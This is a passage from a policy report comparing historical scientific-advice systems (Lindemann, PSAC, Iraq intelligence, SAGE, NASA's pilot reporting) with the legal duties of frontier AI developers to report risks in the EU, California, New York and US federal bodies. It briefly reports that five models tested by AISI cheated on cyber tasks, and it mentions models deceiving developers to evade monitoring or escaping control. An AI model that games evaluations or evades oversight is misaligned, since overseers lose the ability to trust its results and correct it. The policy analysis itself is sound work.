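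Other writers dispute much of this. Langworth, in *Frederick Lindemann*, a defence of Churchill and his adviser, points out that the Air Staff drew up the policy of bombing whole urban areas in late 1941 and the War Cabinet approved it in February 1942, both before Lindemann wrote his paper. On this account, the scientists were arguing over his statistics and how to divide new bombers between attacks on Germany and the war against submarines. Churchill gave bombing Germany a slight priority, partly to satisfy Stalin, but still gave the anti-submarine force enough aircraft to do its job. Langworth adds that Lindemann had brought several of his critics to Churchill's attention. He also quotes Churchill's private secretary, John Colville, as saying that Churchill was never persuaded of a course merely because he liked the people who argued for it.

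Langworth is a committed admirer of Churchill, but the dates seriously undermine Snow's version. Snow had loyalties too, as he had been Tizard's friend and was using the family's papers. In an appendix reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Snow's Appendix Answers Critics*, he later accepted that Lindemann may have recognised radar's importance from the start, but maintained that Lindemann nearly ruined the programme by putting his own devices first. American Heritage's *Whose Radar* reaches a similar view. It credits Lindemann with foreseeing that an enemy could jam radar, but considers him more a critic of radar than a champion of it and calls the aerial mines a waste of time and money.

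Lindemann was a capable scientist with good access to the Prime Minister, and he was right about some things and wrong about others. This makes the case more useful than Snow's original version. The other scientists could see and correct his figures, but nobody had to settle who was right before the Prime Minister relied on the figures. Lindemann could also argue his side in private, whereas on the committee in 1935 he had to argue in front of Hill and Blackett.

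Snow concluded that Britain should never again tolerate a "scientific overlord", however wise. The Spectator (1962) replied that nobody can stop a prime minister or president from having a favourite scientist. It said Snow had a stronger case if he wanted a scientific general staff, similar to the chiefs of the armed forces, to give the leader collective advice alongside the favourite's.

### The American president's scientists

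The United States combined a personal adviser with an expert body in 1957. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite that October, President Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the head of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser. He also moved a committee of outside scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Killian chaired. Panels of specialists studied subjects such as missiles and the detection of nuclear tests, and Killian took their conclusions to Eisenhower. The President heard from one person he trusted, and Killian had colleagues who could tell him when he was wrong.

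The arrangement lasted only as long as presidents wanted it. Under President Nixon, a panel led by the physicist Richard Garwin, a committee member, recommended that the government stop paying for a supersonic airliner. The administration kept the report private and continued to promote the aircraft. Garwin argued against the airliner before Congress in 1970, using public information. A lawsuit led to the report's release in 1971. Members of the committee had also criticised the administration's plans for missile defence. In 1973 Nixon abolished both the committee and the post of science adviser.

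The panel's checking had worked, but the process failed after the White House received the report. The administration could suppress a conclusion it disliked, and a scientist who spoke publicly put the whole committee's access at risk. Congress created a permanent White House science office in 1976, so a president can no longer close it alone. But no law can make a president listen to the office's director or appoint one quickly. President Trump left the post without a confirmed director for nearly two years after taking office in 2017.

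### Iraq's weapons

The American and British governments both had large expert bodies with formal procedures and long experience, yet these bodies wrongly assessed Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion.

In the United States, a National Intelligence Estimate is meant to give the combined judgement of all the intelligence agencies. Normally, an official drafts it and specialists from each agency argue over the text. An agency that still disagrees adds a footnote. Outside experts comment, and the agency heads approve the result. Officials told a Senate committee that they would ideally have about three months for this, but they had less than three weeks for the 2002 estimate on Iraq. Senators began asking for it on 9 September, ahead of a vote on war, and work had started by 12 September. Analysts held one all-day meeting on the draft, and the agency heads approved the final text on 1 October.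 Nobody sent it to outside experts. A senior official said these experts would only have formed an "amen chorus", because no one outside held a different view.

The Senate committee found that most of the estimate's main conclusions either overstated the intelligence or had no support in it. The analysts stated, for example, that Iraq "has" chemical and biological weapons. They did not know this, but they had reason to suspect it, since Iraq had lied about such weapons before and couldn't account for its old stocks.

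Analysts thought a certain type of tanker truck might be a sign of chemical or biological weapons activity in Iraq. From sightings of the truck, they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in spring 2002. Largely from that, they judged that Iraq had restarted production and had as much as 500 tonnes of chemical agent. At each step, they did not account for the doubt in the one before. If three such steps had each been 70 per cent likely given the one before, the conclusion would have been only about 34 per cent likely.

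The agencies had ways of catching such errors, including "red teams" whose job is to argue the opposite case. The committee found that nobody used them because nobody saw a need to question whether the weapons existed. It called this "group think", the tendency of group members to adjust their views to what they think is the consensus. Analysts treated sources who denied that Iraq had weapons as liars or as uninformed. When the CIA did ask contractors to study some aluminium tubes that it believed were for enriching uranium, it gave them one day and showed them only material it had chosen. International inspectors later found the tubes fully consistent with Iraq's explanation that they were for artillery rockets, but the CIA rejected that finding.

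Secrecy also made intelligence harder to check. Most of the reporting on mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, code-named CURVE BALL, whom American intelligence officers could not question directly. The CIA protected its own Iraqi sources so closely that many analysts with a legitimate need for the information never saw it. Counting leaks would not capture this drawback of good information security.

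Recorded dissent worked better, but it had limits. The Air Force, which knew most about aircraft, added a footnote saying that Iraq's small drones were more likely intended for purposes other than delivering biological weapons. The committee judged the footnote more accurate than the main text, but a busy reader could have missed it.

The committee could also use the written record to find out what had gone wrong. Its staff interviewed more than 200 people and obtained over 30,000 pages of documents. They found no evidence that political pressure had caused the exaggerations, although three Democratic members added that the report did not fully explain the pressure analysts were under. The White House refused to hand over the President's daily intelligence briefs on Iraq, so the committee couldn't fully establish what policymakers had received.

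The equivalent British body was the Joint Intelligence Committee, whose assessments formed the basis of a dossier the government published in September 2002. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004) reports that a review led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, criticised "over-reliance" on questionable human sources. British intelligence later withdrew important claims from sources in Iraq, including one that biological agents had recently been produced, according to the Acronym Institute. Butler concluded that Iraq had no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons ready for use, the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported. BASIC (2018), an arms control think tank, notes that the British and American inquiries both identified group think.

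Butler found no deliberate distortion and described the blame as collective. He recommended that John Scarlett, who had chaired the committee, should still become head of the foreign intelligence service, MI6, but that future chairs should be "demonstrably beyond influence". The review shows who signed the assessments and why they believed them, but responsibility was spread over so many people that hardly anyone bore it. Tony Blair's informal way of making decisions added to the committee's errors. He tended to decide policy in small meetings without papers circulated in advance, which Butler criticised because ministers outside the circle had little chance to challenge what they heard.

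### SAGE and the pandemic

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised ministers during the Covid-19 pandemic, combined an expert body with personal advisers. Scientists from universities and public agencies assessed the evidence together, and the government's chief scientific adviser, Sir Patrick Vallance, and chief medical officer, Sir Chris Whitty, took the conclusions to the Prime Minister.

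The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) summed up the response of the UK's four governments as often "too little, too late". Some of the delay began with the scientific advice. BBC News reports that leading advisers admitted underestimating how fast the virus was spreading and overestimating their ability to control it. Until mid-March 2020, the plan was to use moderate restrictions to produce a manageable wave of infection over the summer. Vallance told the inquiry that the scientists had been wrong to think they could control the epidemic so precisely. The inquiry's report cited modelling suggesting that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave.

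Few people could check SAGE's advice before ministers used it. The government didn't publish SAGE's membership until May 2020, so outside scientists could not easily tell which specialisms were missing. The inquiry had found in an earlier report on preparedness that ministers did not challenge the advice enough and that advisers lacked the freedom to dissent. Cummings has testified that he and other Downing Street aides warned Johnson on 14 March that the existing plan would overwhelm hospitals. If so, people with personal access to Johnson helped to correct an error that those in the official system had been slow to see.

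The same access could also leave the scientists out of decisions. In August 2020, the government subsidised restaurant meals through Eat Out to Help Out, a scheme that Rishi Sunak had suggested as chancellor and Johnson had approved. The inquiry found that they devised it "in the absence of any scientific advice", BBC News reports, so the scientists had no chance to warn about it beforehand. The inquiry also criticised Johnson's indecision that autumn over tougher restrictions, which a committee had no power to end.

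Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025) reports that the inquiry recommended recruiting SAGE's experts openly to broaden the advice. Open recruitment should help much more if it brings in people with different training and data than if it adds people who think like the existing members.

### Why groups miss what one member knows

An experiment suggests that even a well-meaning group may overlook facts that only one member holds. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. They wrote the profiles so that one candidate was clearly better, with eight favourable facts to four for each rival.

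When every student read all the facts, 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, the researchers divided the facts so that each of the four students saw only two of the best candidate's eight good points, but together they held all eight. Of these groups, 24 per cent chose the best candidate, almost exactly the share of students who had preferred that candidate before the discussion. In another version, where the facts initially led members to favour different rivals, the share was 12 per cent.

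Part of the explanation is probability. Suppose each person has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that all four know then has about a 76 per cent chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact that only one knows has a 30 per cent chance. People also tend to mention facts that support the view they already hold, which makes the problem worse. The participants were students with nothing at stake, but Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) reviewed 65 later studies and found the same general pattern. In the Iraq case, the CIA's secrecy rules had divided the facts much as the experiment did.

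A leader could try to avoid the problem by asking several advisers separately and averaging their answers. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose that n advisers are equally reliable, that each one's estimate has a standard deviation of s around the truth, and that the correlation between any two advisers' errors is r. If r is 0, their errors are unrelated, and if r is 1, they all make the same error. The variance of the average is

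s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

As the leader adds advisers, the (1 − r)/n part shrinks because individual errors cancel out, but the r part stays the same.

Suppose each adviser estimates the percentage chance that a model can do something dangerous and is typically wrong by 20 points. The table gives the standard deviation of the average estimate.

| Number of advisers | Unrelated errors (r = 0) | Partly shared errors (r = 0.5) | Mostly shared errors (r = 0.8) |
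|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 17.3 | 19.0 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 15.5 | 18.3 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 14.5 | 18.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 14.2 | 17.9 |

When advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a hundred advisers do slightly worse than two whose errors are unrelated. People with the same training, employer and sources are likely to have highly correlated errors, so a leader gains more from one adviser with a different background than from a dozen more with the same background. The official who expected an "amen chorus" in 2002 took the experts' agreement as a reason not to consult them. If the experts all relied on the same evidence, their agreement would have been weak evidence that they were right.

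The formula assumes that the advisers answer separately. If they discuss the question beforehand, they may move towards the first speaker's view, which raises r. The formula also assumes that all advisers are equally good. A leader who knows that one is much better should give that person's answer more weight, but leaders who need advice in a technical field find this hard to judge.

### How NASA collects warnings from pilots

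In aviation, a reporting channel has brought out facts that only one person knows. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood the descent procedure. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed.

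The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took it over in 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report what happened. NASA's analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, read each report, phone the sender if they need more detail, and then remove the names. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or others who can fix it.

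The FAA generally imposes no penalty for an accidental breach of the rules if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter about what it has learned, so people who report can see that someone has read their accounts. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a sender's identity.

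The system has clear limits. NASA does not investigate each event, so a report may be mistaken. The reports can't be used to estimate how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to report. NASA can also only warn the FAA, which may do nothing. The system has done well at submission and reply by keeping the office that receives reports separate from the one that punishes mistakes. The 2024 clearinghouse proposal for AI looks weak at both steps.

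### How far the lessons apply to AI

These cases show how personal advisers and expert bodies can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often either arrangement succeeds. There are only a few of them, and most became famous because something went wrong. Governments don't hold inquiries when an accurate assessment helps them avoid a war, and a good private warning may leave no record. We also can't know what would have happened in 1942 with a different adviser.

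Some AI findings are easier to check than intelligence about Iraq was. An analyst in 2002 could not visit the suspected factories, but an evaluator with access to a model can repeat a test, much as the Royal Air Force could send up an aircraft to look for the German navigation beams. A leader who hears an alarming claim about a model's cyber skill can ask for a repeat test before acting. Repeating a test is less useful for judging whether a model would deceive its developer outside the laboratory, or whether a hostile group will try to use it. On these questions, officials will be working from fragmentary evidence, as the Iraq analysts were.

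Advisers on AI are also more likely to have money at stake. Lindemann was attached to his own ideas, such as aerial mines, but he was not selling them. Someone who advises a leader on AI today may run an AI developer or own shares in one, and people with no such interest may know less about the newest models. Snow's case against Lindemann is therefore of little use for judging financial conflicts of interest.

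Members of a body of AI experts could make many of the same errors, because a few companies have trained many of the specialists and evaluators often use similar tests. AISI found that all five models it examined had cheated on cyber tasks, a source of error that several evaluators could easily have shared. If five reports relied on the same flawed test, they would appear to agree strongly.

The sender's anonymity is the hardest part of NASA's method to copy. Removing a pilot's name works because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a competitor may be able to guess which one wrote a report from its description of a new ability. An AI version could still protect individual employees and promise that reports would not lead to punishment, but companies would have to expect others to recognise their reports.

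## What must developers report by law, and to which office?

Developers of frontier models now have some legal duties to report. The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's law came into force in January 2026. New York's duties begin on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a law that requires audits from 2028. Most of the reporting deadlines in these laws concern harm that has already happened. A test result that shows a new danger often only has to be reported by the model's release date.

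### What the European Union requires

The AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause harm across the EU. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Californian and New York laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also add a model that was trained with less computation but has similar abilities. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. Officials can therefore learn that a powerful model is coming while it is still being trained, but the notice does not describe what the model can do.

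The developer must also test the model, reduce any systemic risks and protect it against theft. It must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act doesn't specify a number of days.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out the Act's requirements in more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that follows it can more easily show that it complies with the Act. Signatories send the AI Office two main documents. The first is a framework that explains how the company assesses and controls risk, due within five business days of the company approving it. The second is a Model Report, which argues that a particular model's risks are acceptable and includes any available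 reports from outside evaluators. It is due by the time the model goes on sale in the EU, but the AI Office can accept it up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim version without delay.

The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the type of harm and run from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

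OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft have signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these deadlines, and Meta had declined to sign any of it as of January 2026. Meta must still report serious incidents without undue delay, but if it took three weeks to report one, the Commission would have to show that the delay was undue.

### What the Commission can do with a report

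Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can issue binding requests for documents and information, and fine a developer whose answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

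These powers allow the same institution to verify claims and make decisions, a combination missing from most published American designs. However, the Act does not require the AI Office to test every claim it receives. A Model Report could go unchecked if the office lacked the staff to examine it or had no reason to suspect a problem.

A scientific panel gives the AI Office another source of warnings. It consists of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. They can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or meets the conditions for systemic risk but has not been classed that way. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer.

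An alert can prompt the Commission to test the model, but the Commission may decide not to. The panel is valuable mainly because it doesn't have to wait for a company to report. Its members could notice from published research that a model has a dangerous ability that its developer missed or played down. This would be harder with a model that nobody outside the company has used.

### California's two kinds of report

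The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and adds duties for "large" developers with annual revenue above $500 million. All developers covered by the law, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That authority does not have to be OES, so the most urgent reports may go elsewhere first.

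OES takes reports through an online portal that, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The centre is a sensible place to send a report about hacking, but if a report concerned a biological hazard, someone there would need to recognise that it should go to another agency.

The law defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The only other category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious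 injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

If thieves copy a released model and nobody has yet been hurt, a developer that has signed the EU Code must tell the AI Office within five days. California's definition of a critical safety incident does not cover the theft alone, although officials could do most to prepare in the weeks after a theft.

Large developers must also send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, notes that the legislature did not define "internal use" and suggests that the term may refer to updates or modifications to a model. A company could also read it as including staff use of an unreleased model to write code, which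 would cover much more activity.

A large developer must publish a summary of its assessments of the risk to the public by the time it releases a new model, so officials may learn the results no earlier than anyone else. The company may remove details to protect trade secrets or national security. It must keep the full version for five years, but the law does not require it to send that version to OES.

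### New York's shorter deadline and Illinois's audits

New York's RAISE Act changed considerably before it was final, so older summaries can be wrong about both its duties and its penalties. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a text closer to California's law and signed the amendments in March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026).

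New York's final law has the same definition of a critical safety incident as California's but a much shorter deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition prevents a company from postponing the deadline by prolonging its internal investigation. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

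In New York, developers report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending act, requires large developers to pay for the office in proportionate shares and to file a disclosure statement that names three contacts for official questions. Large developers must also send the office summaries about internal use every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule.

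Illinois's SB 315 requires an independent audit every year from 2028, which the other two states do not. An auditor can look for gaps between what a company reports and what it does. But an annual audit would be a slow way to find a dangerous ability, since a model can improve substantially within a month.

The main duties to report to an office in the EU, California and New York are as follows.

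| Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality rule | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: model crosses the systemic-risk threshold, or the developer learns that it will | Two weeks | European Commission | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU: release of a model with systemic risk | Under the Code, a Model Report by release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office | As above; the company publishes a summary only in some cases | As above, for breaching the Act |
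| EU: serious incident | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | As above | As above, for breaching the Act |
| California: critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public records requests | $1 million per violation |
| California: incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Depends on the authority | $1 million per violation |
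| California: assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company sets | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public records requests; staff see it only if they need to | $1 million per violation |
| New York: critical safety incident | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt from public records requests | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
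| New York: incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Depends on the authority | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| New York: assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another schedule the office agrees to | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt from public records requests; only authorised staff see it | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

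For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum penalty is €600 million, while either state's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. The state penalties also apply only to large developers, although smaller companies that train frontier models have the same duty to report incidents.

### What the laws leave out

The biggest gap is that a developer could meet every reporting deadline and still leave all the governments uninformed of a finding until the day the model went on sale. In the biological case used earlier to test the clearinghouse design, an evaluator makes her finding five weeks before release. Nobody has been hurt, so the finding is not a critical safety incident in California or New York. The public summary and the EU's Model Report are not due until release. If the company also judged that its own staff's use of the model posed a catastrophic risk, a summary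 could reach the two states at the next quarterly date, which might be months away.

None of the state offices has to verify what it receives. OES must "review" reports from developers and may review those from the public, and New York's office has the same instruction. Reviewing could mean a thorough investigation or just reading the form. The form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use. The reporting rules give neither office a right to run the model. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the state needs evidence from outside the reports to prove that a statement is false.

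The offices don't have to pass reports on, either. The California Legislature allowed OES and the state's Attorney General to send incident reports to the Governor, legislators, other state agencies or the federal government. It told them to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before sharing a report, but didn't tell them to consider the risks of not sharing it. The sharing provision doesn't mention the summaries about internal use. New York's office may share both kinds of report, and it has to consider sending them to the Attorney General. In the EU, the developer informs national authorities, so its view of what is "appropriate" can determine whether a country's security agencies hear from it directly.

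The two states' quarterly summaries provide the best coverage of internal use before release. The EU's duties mostly depend on a company placing a model on the market, so a developer that kept its best model for its own research might have to tell the Commission little beyond the first notice, even though a model can escape its developer's control without ever being on the market.

Outside evaluators have no reporting channel of their own. They can use California's and New York's public forms, but these are for critical safety incidents, and officials may leave a public report unread. California bans contracts that stop certain employees from warning the Attorney General or a federal authority. The ban protects only developers' employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, so a non-disclosure agreement could still prevent an outside evaluator from giving such a warning. In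 the EU, whistleblower law protects contractors as well as staff who report breaches of the AI Act, but an evaluator may be worried about a model whose developer has broken no rule. She could also try to persuade the scientific panel to act, if her contract lets her talk to it.

The laws also contain few provisions on replying to reports. California requires a large developer to send monthly updates to an employee who raises a concern internally, but it doesn't require OES to tell a developer what it concluded from a report. OES will publish an annual summary without names starting on 1 January 2027, and New York's office will do the same a year later. Those summaries may help legislators see whether the system works, but they will come too late to help a company decide whether to delay a release.

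### What developers promise to tell governments

Developers could fill some of these gaps voluntarily, and several have said they would. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent.

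One criterion scored companies on what they would share with other companies and with governments. Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 90 per cent. Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level, and G42 promised detailed information to the UAE government. Seven of the 12 companies scored 25 per cent or less. Google DeepMind, which scored 50 per cent, only aimed to inform "appropriate government authorities", and only if a model had reached one of its critical levels and posed a material risk to public safety. OpenAI scored 10 per cent because it mentioned working with governments without specifying what it would tell them.

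Companies can also weaken their promises. In February 2025 xAI promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies. By August it had changed the wording to "we may notify". Stelling and colleagues found no published reason for the change, and they caution that a company may tighten its internal practice while loosening its public wording. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the version they quote, so its promise may have changed too.

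These scores measure what companies' documents say rather than how companies behave. OpenAI had made no promise to alert anyone if a model reached its "Critical" level, yet in August 2026 it said publicly that it couldn't rule out that level for GPT-6 Astra. But officials can't base their plans on a warning that a company is free not to give. The researchers also found that no company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, so the policies don't help the evaluator in the biological case.

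The wording of a developer's framework matters more under California's law, because the state can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. A company can avoid almost all of this legal risk by writing "may notify" instead of "will notify immediately." The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, unless regulators or the public press them to be specific.

Earlier promises to the White House had a similar weakness. Starting in 2023, a total of 16 companies agreed to eight commitments, including one to share information about risks with governments and with each other. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic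 met the standard for sharing information with government, because they had signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

All 16 companies belonged to a consortium run by that institute, but the researchers found no evidence that members used it to give the government non-public information. Some of the other 14 companies may have briefed officials privately, which a study of public documents would miss. The White House had not set up a way to monitor the commitments, so outsiders could not find out. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company has kept them.

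### One recipient or several?

A developer that operates in Europe, California and New York may have to report the same incident to three offices. Each has its own form and deadline, and the EU also uses different definitions. Critics can reasonably say that this takes time from the people trying to contain the incident. It also creates more copies of sensitive information that could be stolen. Perhaps most seriously, no office is clearly responsible for the whole response.

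The argument for several recipients is that any one of them may fail. An office can lose its staff, misread a report or come under pressure to ignore it. When mandatory reporting to the US Bureau of Industry and Security ended in January 2025, no other office had a legal right to similar reports. The EU's AI Office already existed, but developers had no duty to report to it until August 2025, and neither California nor New York had passed its law. A US president can't close an office in Brussels or New York, although federal legislation could override the state laws.

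Suppose each of three offices has a one in five chance of overlooking a serious report. If their failures are unrelated, all three will overlook it less than 1 per cent of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). In practice their failures will be related, because they depend on the same company's account. If the developer leaves out the most worrying test result, all three will be misled. Additional recipients protect against a careless or compromised office, but a government needs its own means of checking to catch a careless or dishonest developer. The Commission has such means, and the two state offices lack them.

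Much of the duplication is avoidable. California can let a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal reporting standard, even if the state receives no copy. New York has a similar rule but requires the developer to send the state's office a copy of each incident report when it sends the original to federal authorities. New York's version is better, since sending a copy takes the developer very little effort and gives the state its own record. If the EU and the states accepted a common form, due by the shortest applicable deadline, a developer could send one report to every office at once. The offices would still have to agree which of them should lead the response, and none of these laws specifies how they should decide.

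## How does the US federal government receive assessments?

California and New York require some reports from developers, but federal law has no equivalent. A developer that wants to tell the US government what its tests have found has three routes. It can let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examine the model. It can use a classified process that began with an executive order in June 2026, in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency for communications and codes, has the main role. Or it can go to the people around the president, some of whom have led a new Super Intelligence Force since October. These routes developed separately and deal with different risks.

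### CAISI's voluntary tests

CAISI has been the government's main technical contact with developers since it was called the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under its early agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to major new models before and after release. By July 2026 it was also working with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Its scientists examine unreleased models and study, among other things, whether hostile groups could use them to develop chemical or biological weapons.

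Companies take part voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not cover other frontier developers or provide for informing the public about the tests.

CAISI also has little money. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. At the cost per person assumed in the 2024 clearinghouse proposal, this would pay for about 19 people, who would have to test models as well as handle reports.

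CAISI's leadership changed twice in 2026. In April Collin Burns left the director's post within a week of taking it. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the government gave no reason, although an official indicated that the appointment had been temporary from the start. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then became acting director, and CAISI still had no permanent head in early November.

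Burns's removal illustrates a difficulty in staffing any office that tests frontier models. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, Khan argues that a credible evaluator has to hire people who have worked for the developers, because hardly anyone else has the necessary expertise. Those people may be biased towards a former employer, so Khan proposes rules on when staff must stand aside from a case and how long they must wait before moving between the office and a developer. Excluding anyone who has worked for a company that is out of favour shrinks an already small pool of candidates, and may make the next director more cautious about findings the White House will dislike.

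CAISI has been absent from some of the administration's main decisions on AI. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that in July the White House started Gold Eagle, a scheme for coordinating reports of software flaws, and named Commerce as a participant but not CAISI. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office.

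CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September, President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in many official documents, as STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) explains.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gives three departments 60 days to design a classified way of testing models' cyber abilities. They are the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the NSA's director; and Homeland Security, acting through CISA. They must consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science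 adviser and the director of NIST. The order doesn't mention CAISI.

The tests produce a benchmark, a standard measure for comparing models. A model whose cyber abilities pass a threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA and others. The wording doesn't make clear whether the director sets the threshold, judges each model or does both. In practice, an official who sets the threshold largely decides which models cross it.

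Designation as a covered frontier model imposes no duties on the developer. Under a voluntary framework, the developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. It can also give the government access to the model, with protections for confidentiality and trade secrets, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early. Elsewhere, the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might benefit from such models. They could use one to find and repair their weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.

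Under the order, the government can have access to a model for "up to 30 days" before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. Some reports instead describe this as 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April, the order would allow officials to start testing on 30 January. Counting back 30 days from the public release, they would start on 2 March, a day after the banks. Because the order says "up to", a developer that offered only two days would still comply.

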